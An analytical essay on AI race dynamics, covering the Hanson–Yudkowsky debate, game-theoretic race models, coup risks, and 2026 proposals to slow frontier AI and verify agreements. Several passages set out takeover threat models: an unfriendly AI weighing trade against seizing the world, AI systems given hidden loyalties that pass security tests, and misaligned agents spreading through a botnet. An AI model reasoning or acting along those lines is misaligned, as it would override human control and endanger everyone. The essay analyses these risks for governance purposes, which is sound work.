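Hanson wrote, in a post collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists. One group's belief is enough because the others then have to defend themselves. The war can exist without any shooting, since a country may do best by growing its economy for years, or by letting its rivals wear each other out, and turning its wealth into weapons only at the end. Until then it looks much like any other prosperous country, so its neighbours can't easily tell whether it is preparing for war.

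Big technologies add to the tension because they change who is ahead. Whoever is behind has a better chance when the outcome is less predictable, so a coming transition gives weaker competitors hope and frightens stronger ones.

Hanson's main example was the copying of human minds, the largest disruption he could foresee. If the techniques for scanning and modelling brains were ready while computers were still expensive, copied workers would replace people gradually as computers got cheaper. Even if a late breakthrough made one group rich suddenly, war would still be a choice. Hanson hoped that companies selling copied minds would instead pursue profits and let themselves depend on each other because each expected the others to do the same, which would make peaceful expectations self-fulfilling too.

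He agreed that people should watch for signs that a powerful group had chosen war, but he didn't count discussion of the possibility as strong evidence. He thought governments overrate the prize for coming first, exaggerate the harm of letting someone else lead, and pick races they can't win. The commercial history of AI has mostly supported his view that coming first matters less than governments think, since OpenAI's early start didn't stop Anthropic from overtaking it in revenue.

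### When belief decides the outcome

Yudkowsky replied that prophecies can be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape, where the result depends on whether the participants share, and so on what they expect of each other. Fear and trust don't change the result in a smooth landscape, which produces no winner, or on a cliff, which produces one.

Two small tables show the difference. Countries A and B each choose whether to share their technology or race, and each pair of numbers shows how good the result is for A and then for B. In the steep case, the payoffs might be these:

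| Steep | B shares | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by sharing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by sharing and 1 by racing. A's best choice therefore depends on p, the probability that B will race. Sharing is worth 4(1 − p) to A on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so sharing is better when p is below one half. When p is 40%, sharing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. When p is 60%, sharing is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. An angry speech that raised A's estimate of p from 40% to 60% would be enough to start a race, even though the technology hadn't changed. Both countries would then get 1 instead of the 4 they could have had by sharing.

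For the cliff, only the payoff to a country that races alone changes, from 3 to 10:

| Cliff | B shares | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by racing whatever B does. Even if A were certain that B would share, it would get 10 by racing but only 4 by sharing. Both would still prefer 4 each to 1 each, but neither would share even if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and the steep case a trust dilemma.

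In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma that is harder to escape than the nuclear arms race. As evidence, he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling weapons. But those countries were already fighting, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how rivals at peace, the kind Hanson had in mind, would act.

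Yudkowsky's reply also addresses only part of Hanson's worry. Yudkowsky explains when the belief that one project will win can produce a winner, but that belief can lead to war whether or not any project could win. Hanson made this point later in the exchange by imagining a human who announces a plan to squash an ant and badly underestimates how the ant can respond. He wrote that even if AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that say theirs will do so could cause serious conflict.

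### Is the prize really worth 10?

The cliff table assumes that racing alone brings a large and safe reward. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reward can't be both decisive and safe. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a machine that can defeat great powers would also threaten the country that built it. And whoever controlled the machine could overthrow that country's government.

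A country building superintelligence could avoid provoking an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, which would be difficult with such large data centres. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case its own victory would be far from certain.

These dangers could change the best choice. If a disaster has a payoff of −10 and a lone racer has a 30% chance of causing one, the expected payoff from racing alone falls from 10 to 4, the same as for sharing. With any higher risk, a country that trusts its rival to share should share too, which turns the cliff table into a steep one.

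Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other country does.) With the corrected payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that rivals with enough to lose don't need to trust each other completely.

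In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build it and accept a 10% risk to all of humanity. If it put the chance of China going ahead at 5%, it would hold back, so its decision depends on its guess about China's plans.

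*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* works out how such choices depend on the severity of a catastrophe, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of one. When the rivals are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. When a catastrophe would be more severe, both racing and both pausing can be stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the rivals trust each other. When it would be severe enough, both pause even without trust. In another case, the leader pauses because it is already likely to win, while the follower races because this is its chance to catch up.

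In this model, believing that superintelligence is definitely possible makes a race more likely, and so does believing that the winner will take everything. Persuading governments of Yudkowsky's claim therefore makes it harder for them to pause, even if the claim is true. This makes Hanson's complaint about careless talk look more reasonable, though it isn't a reason to hide the claim.

### Racing to the precipice

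Expectations also affect how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first AI matters and each team can go faster by neglecting safety.

Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, while if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the attitude Hanson called total war.

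Consider teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins, and that happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when:

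s = µ / (en)

If the calculated safety level is above 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams hated each other half as much (e = 0.5), they would choose complete safety and the risk would be zero.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. When µ is 2, which makes skill count for more, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

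| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger usually rises when teams know more about capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its margin allows. With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster four times out of five. Rivals who know they are exactly level take no precautions.

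Extra teams also nearly always increase the risk. One exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the risk is then 1.3% with two teams but only 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model probably exaggerates how reckless real companies would be. Its teams have no laws to obey and no customers to lose, and a unit of caution always cancels out a unit of skill. The model may also overstate the benefits of ignorance of rivals' strength. Secrecy might make developers more careful, but it might also make governments more reckless. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and go to war expecting to win.

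Yudkowsky's plan for reducing enmity was to have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. If one project planned to impose libertarianism and another social democracy, each would have a reason to beat the other. If both meant to build an AI that followed the same extrapolated wishes, it would matter less who finished first, and e in the model would be close to 0. But each project would have to believe that the other intended to build such an AI and was able to.

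### Would the winner use its power?

Even if a race leaves one actor able to rule the world, that actor still has to decide to do it. Yudkowsky thought the decision would be easy for an AI whose goals had nothing to do with human welfare. He put the value of trading with people at 10 units of whatever the AI wanted, and the value of taking over the universe at 1,000. Everything humans use, including the atoms in their bodies, could serve the AI's goals better in some other form.

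With these numbers, if a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would still gain by trying to take over whenever its chance of success was above 1%. But this conclusion depends on the AI wanting far more than trade can provide. If trade were worth 10 and taking over were worth 11, it would need about a 91% chance of success.

Hanson agreed that an AI that already saw itself in a total war would choose to fight. But he wrote that Yudkowsky hadn't yet defined an "unfriendly" AI, so it wasn't clear that this description fitted any AI with unusual goals. It was fair to ask for a definition, but this is a weak reply to the numerical argument. An AI could take everything because it wanted the materials, without thinking of itself as at war, just as a builder clears a site without being at war with the insects on it.

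Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to describe a human project that planned to build a friendly AI and let it take charge. To Hanson, announcing such a plan sounded like declaring total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that he traded with the world every time he went to a supermarket, and that a total war ought to include at least one stabbing. When he asked what Hanson would do if AI really were winner-take-all, Hanson said that in a total war he would fight to win, or to help those who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky complained that this skipped the obvious question of how to avoid the war. Hanson's answer also supports his original warning, because it shows that he would fight a total war once he accepted that one existed, even though he hated the idea.

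Unlike Yudkowsky's imagined AI, people care about human welfare, but some would still take control if they could, for good reasons as well as bad ones. Decent people are more likely to do so the more dangerous they think it is to leave power unclaimed. Shulman argued that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might all try to take control if they expected a wasteful scramble for resources or something worse otherwise. He wrote that a state with a lead in copied minds could disarm the world's dictatorships.

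In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. If AI can do their jobs, a head of government could replace them with systems loyal to nobody else. The head of an AI company could give military systems secret loyalties that pass every security test and take effect only after the army deploys the systems. A few insiders could also keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power step by step.

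The study can't show how likely any of this is, because no AI can yet replace an army. But it changes whose choice matters, because a country that doesn't want to rule the world may still contain someone who does. If 20 insiders could each misuse the AI alone, and each had a 2% chance of being willing to, the chance that at least one was willing would be 33%. If misuse required two willing insiders, the chance of having them would be about 6%.

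Katzke and Futerman add that racing makes the problem worse. A government that wants to finish first has to work quickly and in secret, so voters and legislators have little chance to decide who will control the result. They consider this a serious flaw in the argument that the United States must win to protect democracy.

### Is one ruler worse than many?

Yudkowsky didn't think every singleton would be a disaster, and he found a future without one "obviously abhorrent". He feared that if many independent powers could attack each other at any time, they would have to spend enormous resources on defence. Without a central system of property rights, they would also rush to seize whatever was left in space, and the future would belong to those who spread fastest and cared about nothing else. He took this fear partly from Hanson, who had described the wasteful race to colonise the universe in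 a paper and called it burning the cosmic commons.

Yudkowsky's other reason was to prevent cruelty. A world that successfully bans slavery must be able to stop people from doing certain things with what they own. If a computer can run conscious minds, somebody could torture vast numbers of them in a distant star system and defend it against all rescuers, so Yudkowsky wanted rules that applied everywhere. If AI improved too slowly for anyone to take over, he would still have tried to create such rules through a constitutional government of copied minds, with its highest powers controlled by majority vote.

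Readers of his post objected strongly. One feared any government with absolute power, however people chose it, because a democracy can make terrible mistakes and the people who write its constitution may not want to give up power. This reader preferred rival powers, even if many people died, because freedom would return from time to time, whereas under a singleton some tyrant would eventually take control and nobody could ever remove him. Yudkowsky replied that power corrupts humans but needn't corrupt a well-designed AI. He agreed that designing such an AI, and trusting the people who set it up, would be hard.

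Another reader proposed that a hundred well-armed neighbours could force the torturer to stop. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing. The reader answered that a healthy society could check roughly what its members used their resources for. Shulman pointed out that Bostrom counted even a shared moral code as a singleton, and the reader replied that by that standard we already live in one.

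So the quarrel was partly about a word, but the two sides also disagreed over which mistake would be easier to undo. Shulman thought that a singleton could dissolve itself if it proved a bad idea, whereas nobody could call back a wave of colonists. That is true if the singleton wants to be corrected, but the critics were worried that it wouldn't want to be.

Hanson's objection was narrower than theirs. He agreed that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war they might have to fight to create it.

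### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Hanson's warning now applies to governments. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and argued against burdening developers with European-style regulation. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws the same month, but it never came into force.

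*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of these statements, including similar ones from China. In 2018 Xi Jinping called on the country to occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. The same month, Beijing published rules for generative AI that dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. China's government debates these matters in private, so Abiri has to infer its motives from public statements and rule changes.

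Abiri calls the reasoning behind these policies the Regulation Sacrifice. It asks countries to give up safety rules now in exchange for a lead that will protect them later. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, then argues that the policy fails even so, because it depends on three assumptions that he considers false:

- A lead gained by deregulating will last. Abiri answers that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
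- Rules slow innovation down. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that good regulation can encourage invention.
- A faster country is a safer one. He argues that deregulation makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier at first, later helps more people make biological weapons, and finally pushes countries to deploy AGI that they can't control.

His case against a lasting lead is weaker than it looks, because a small gap in test scores can mean a lead of several months. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it may not be a good guide to AI. The point about safety is stronger. If a country speeds up by removing safeguards and its rival copies the result within months, both end up with a more dangerous technology and neither has much of a lead.

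Abiri also thinks the race story survives because it is useful. In his prepared notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The threat from China was an argument against regulating a social network years before anyone applied it to superintelligence.

But company leaders have changed their position since then. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate that pausing American AI development would hand the power of AI to adversaries. On 12 September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported more controlled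 development.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that the government could add some guardrails, but said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said at the White House on 29 September that the race would have only a winner and a loser, according to ПРАЙМ's *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026).

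Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, but others disagree. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence as a reason for America not to pause. Chinese officials could make the same argument by quoting Trump. If the landscape is steep, each side's statements could persuade the other to race even if neither had firmly decided to. Before Trump spoke on 29 September, however, the White House had announced that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and China's foreign ministry said it was ready to talk.

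## What it would take to avoid a single winner

A channel for discussing AI incidents doesn't commit Washington or Beijing to anything, but such talks could lead to binding agreements. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that even special effort could get the world out of a winner-take-all landscape.

In a smooth landscape there is nothing to get out of, because no single actor comes to dominate. The main remedies for the other two landscapes need different people to cooperate, and they fail in different ways:

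| Remedy | Who has to agree | Steep landscape | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the technology | The leader, then its rivals | Works | Fails if one private discovery is enough to win |
| Share the profits | Each company that might win | Makes losing less costly | Fails once courts can't enforce the promise |
| Defences for everyone | Nobody, but someone has to pay | Works | Works only if they hold against much better AI |
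| One joint project | The main AI powers and their companies | Works | Works only if no serious rival stays outside |
| Slowdown with inspection | The main AI powers and their companies | Works even if inspectors are slow | Works only if inspectors catch cheats very quickly |

### Competition without end

Avoiding a single winner could leave the world with a competition that nobody can stop. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farming, for example, spread because it supported more people, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers.

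Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give a competitive advantage. Separate states could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a country could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that coordination then fails, and an 80% chance that defence then has no strong advantage. If nothing else can stop the competition, they should put the chance of an evolutionary future at about 45%, assuming humanity survives that long.

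A conqueror would satisfy the first condition, so a single winner is one way to stop endless competition. Avoiding both requires coordination, defence, or a world government that no single member controls.

### Sharing the technology

Sharing the leader's technology would prevent a single winner even where a small lead brings a large advantage, because it removes the lead. But the leader has to give up its advantage, and its rivals have to trust that it hasn't kept something back. Rivals already get a good deal of the leader's technology without its consent, through copying and distillation.

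Distillation undermines one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one AI to pull far ahead of the others. He thought AIs with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. In 2008, as he pointed out in the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, nobody could buy a standard database of knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Distillation now allows something close to that.

Laboratories also have to share results quickly relative to the pace of progress. Suppose they exchange results once a month, and one of them keeps working at the usual pace while the others wait for the next exchange. By then, that laboratory has gained 12% on the others if capability doubles every six months, but a factor of about 1,000 if it doubles every three days. The same pact would prevent a single winner in the first case but not in the second, so whether AI is winner-take-all depends partly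 on how often laboratories share.

A follower with all the leader's ideas but only a tenth of its chips would still be far behind. Publishing everything would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them. Partly for that reason, the best-known proposal of 2026, Dario Amodei's, would reduce sharing with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation.

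Hanson hoped that trade would keep any one group from breaking away. He suggested that highly automated factories could each specialise and send parts to one another. Yudkowsky replied that computers could cheaply send hard problems to distant specialised machines, but mostly solved them on their own general-purpose chips. Chatbot users now send their hard problems to distant data centres, so Hanson's view looks more plausible than it did. But the leader's dependence on other groups protects them only while it can't make what it buys from them, and better AI might help it learn how.

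### Sharing the profits

"The Windfall Clause," a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with world output. This would share the money but leave the technology with the companies that control it. Signing early costs a company little, because it will probably never have to pay. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company pledges 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. It would owe $360 billion on a profit of $3 trillion and nothing on a profit of $50 billion.

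Companies can promise to share the winner's gains without waiting for a treaty. The promise makes losing less bad, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more care when they mind losing less. But it does nothing about a government's AI project or about military power. It also depends on courts that can make the company pay. If AI had made the company stronger than the state, the rest of the world would be relying on the company's goodwill.

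Assadi calls the general difficulty a commitment problem. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting, but the first country might then use its larger share to demand the rest. AI raises the same fear, and *Against racing to AGI* considers a preventive war particularly plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

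Countries could back their promises with deposits. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for environmental treaties, under which countries deposit large sums when they sign and lose them if they break the rules. This could work for AI in a steep landscape, where cheating brings a limited gain. On a cliff, an actor that took over the world could probably take its deposit back, and the deposit would have to be impossibly large to deter it in the first place. With Yudkowsky's payoffs of 10 for trade and 1,000 for taking over, an AI would prefer trade only if it stood to lose a deposit worth more than 990.

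### Defences for everyone

If every country could defend itself cheaply, none would have to rely on another's promises. Assadi gives North Korea as an example of how far defence can make up for weakness. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it much more influence than its economy alone would. Distance can also protect people. Farmers displaced foragers across the continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the Andaman Islands, where some people still live by foraging.

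AI companies could strengthen defences by giving new models to defenders first. If hospitals need eight weeks to install software fixes, giving security teams a new model 90 days before it goes on sale leaves enough time to repair the flaws they find with it, but two weeks would be too short. The head start protects hospitals against customers who misuse the model and rivals who copy it later, but not against the company itself or a government that seizes the model on the first day.

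If transformative AI is winner-take-all, the leader is the main danger, so everyone else needs defences that hold against better AI than their own. A missile submarine under the ice may meet that standard, but few software defences obviously do.

A defence can also make attack easier. Assadi points out that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might use its own nuclear weapons to conquer the world. If every country could block them, the country with the best conventional army might be able to conquer the world instead. Countries would therefore have to choose defences that protect people without allowing the defender to attack others safely, which is easier to do with software fixes than with missile shields.

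### One joint project

Countries could also end the race by building the most advanced AI together. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar for atomic energy, called the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work, starting with mining, and no great power could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, but the Americans wanted to keep them until inspections were working. Each side feared what the other might do during the transition, and the plan failed.

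A joint AI project would face the same argument over who gives up what, and when. Its members would also have to merge or close competing companies, including some of the most valuable in the world. If the project left out a few large companies, it might still prevent a single winner in a steep landscape, since it would have most of the chips and could share its results. On a cliff, though, one of those companies could make the decisive discovery.

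A member country could also copy the project's weights and leave, and it would then start with everything the others had. The members could reduce this risk by splitting the keys to the weights so that none of them could run the model alone, but a single disgruntled member could then stop the project.

### Catching a cheat

An agreed slowdown requires less, because each country keeps its own project and only has to develop AI more slowly. But each country has to know that the others are slowing down too. Yudkowsky suggested source-code inspection and continuous monitoring, though he added that much less work might be necessary if rational agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma anyway.

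Assadi doubts some people's prediction that advanced AIs will make reliable agreements by showing each other their code, because systems built like today's might understand their own code about as well as people understand their own brains. The source code that runs today's models is fairly short and reveals little about what they do, which depends mostly on weights that nobody can read like a program.

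Experts can miss a deliberate flaw even in code they can read. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for a nuclear inspection device that would give false results but look correct to expert reviewers. The device had to compare an object with a real warhead and report only whether they matched. The winning program secretly changed how much data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a bomb. A country could then have dismantled fakes, received credit for disarming and kept its real weapons. The same problem affects "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, an idea Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman.

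Monitoring looks more promising because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips. Inspectors can see a big new data centre from space during construction, well before anyone trains a model there, but they can't see what an existing one is doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. It compares this to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

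Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips keep records for the inspectors by occasionally saving a copy of the weights they are working on, and that the owner then prove what training produced those weights. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 1,000 of them to cheat. Inspectors who check 500 chips at random each month have a 39% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 78% chance within three months. If the country cheats with 10,000 chips, the chance in the first month is 99%. But random checks will never find a chip that nobody registered, so the inspectors also have to track chips from the factory.

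No system for verifying international AI agreements is running yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, using security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs to be built or tested against a determined cheat, so nobody can guarantee detection within a given number of weeks, though large projects should be much easier to catch than small ones.

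The faster AI improves, the faster inspectors need to catch cheating. Suppose everyone else pauses and one country cheats for three months before anyone notices. If capability doubles every three months, that country ends up twice as capable as the others. If it doubles every two weeks, the country ends up about 90 times as capable. If governments then argue for four more weeks over how to respond while the country keeps working, it ends up about 2.5 times as capable as the others in the slow case and about 360 times as capable in the fast one.

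These figures may exaggerate the danger, because a secret project would have fewer chips than an open one and couldn't use its rivals' discoveries while they were pausing. If it could work only a quarter as fast, the 90-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Even so, an agreement is much more likely to work if it starts before AI progress becomes very fast. This fits Sytsma's simulations, in which late action did little against an intelligence explosion.

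### The attempts of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

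1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The global talks could also cover a "speed limit" on self-improvement, Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

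Rivals backed Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement.

President Trump called the danger a hoax (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) and argued that winning would itself help deal with AI's risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without permission. He is right that a company can slow down alone, but he ignores the reason for an agreement, which is that each company expects the others to overtake it if it does.

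China's government also objected to the essay. Its foreign ministry criticised fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from AI governance.

Amodei gave China some reason for suspicion, since he wanted America to slow down while keeping its lead. The New Indian Express compares his plan to a case in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* in which the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. In that model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, so cutting off its chips doesn't solve the problem. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

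Democracies could slow down on their own for only a limited time. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese companies continue at the pace both had kept before. China would catch up in a year. If the lead were twelve months, catching up would take two years. Export controls could extend that time, and so could the slowdown itself, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy.

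Competition law was also an obstacle to the second step, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. An agreement to avoid a single winner therefore needs the consent of lawmakers and courts as well as the companies.

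The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would be hard for new companies to meet and would protect the large ones. It also questions the independence of METR, the most likely evaluator, because one of its funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The concern about newcomers is serious whatever Amodei's motives are, because four companies that slow down together might prevent each other from winning while still keeping everyone else out.

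In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and independent tests, and to let the government block unsafe models. He also wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

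A waiting period between AI generations would make a lead less dangerous. Suppose each AI needs a month to build a successor twice as capable. Without a wait, a company three months ahead of its rival is 8 times as capable. A 90-day wait stretches each round to about four months, so the same lead makes the company only about 1.7 times as capable. Older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. But a company that started level with the others and secretly skipped the wait for a year would go through twelve doublings to their three, making it 512 times as capable as they were.

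The waiting period may also be easier to check than a general speed limit. A limit on the rate of progress requires measuring the frontier, and the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can do that. An inspector enforcing a waiting period needs to know only when a model finished training and what it has worked on since. That still takes good access, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have let evaluators in but shown them less than an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

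Others thought the proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside tests "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without those four can't prevent a single winner, because any of them might be the winner. Al Jazeera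 reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year.

So far, the clearest results are one company's six-week delay, its 14-day rule and some access for evaluators. None of it binds a rival.

### Who controls the inspectors?

States and communities can sometimes keep an agreement without anyone ruling over them. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who stopped overfishing in the 1970s by limiting licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their first spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves by watching each other. Countries also cooperated to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But a fisher who cheats gets some extra fish, whereas a cheat in a winner-take-all AI race might get everything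 before the others could respond.

An inspectorate for AI would need more power than most international bodies have. The International Atomic Energy Agency can help countries with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help from any it finds seeking weapons, but it can't force anyone to stop. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If AI capability were doubling every two weeks, an inspectorate would have far less than three years to act.

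Assadi writes that global bodies able to enforce their own decisions would amount to a world government. If an agency could enter any data centre, shut down any project and overrule any country that objected, it would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. In 2008, Yudkowsky counted a federated world government with its own military as one kind of singleton. He also imagined a "galactic operating system" that the population could control with an 80% majority vote.

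The voting rule would determine how well such a body worked. Suppose it has ten members, and each has an independent 90% chance of voting promptly to stop a cheat. If all ten have to agree, the body acts in time only 35% of the time. If eight votes are enough, it acts in time 93% of the time, and with six it almost always does. But a lower threshold also makes the body easier to misuse. If six votes are enough, any six members could turn it against the other four.

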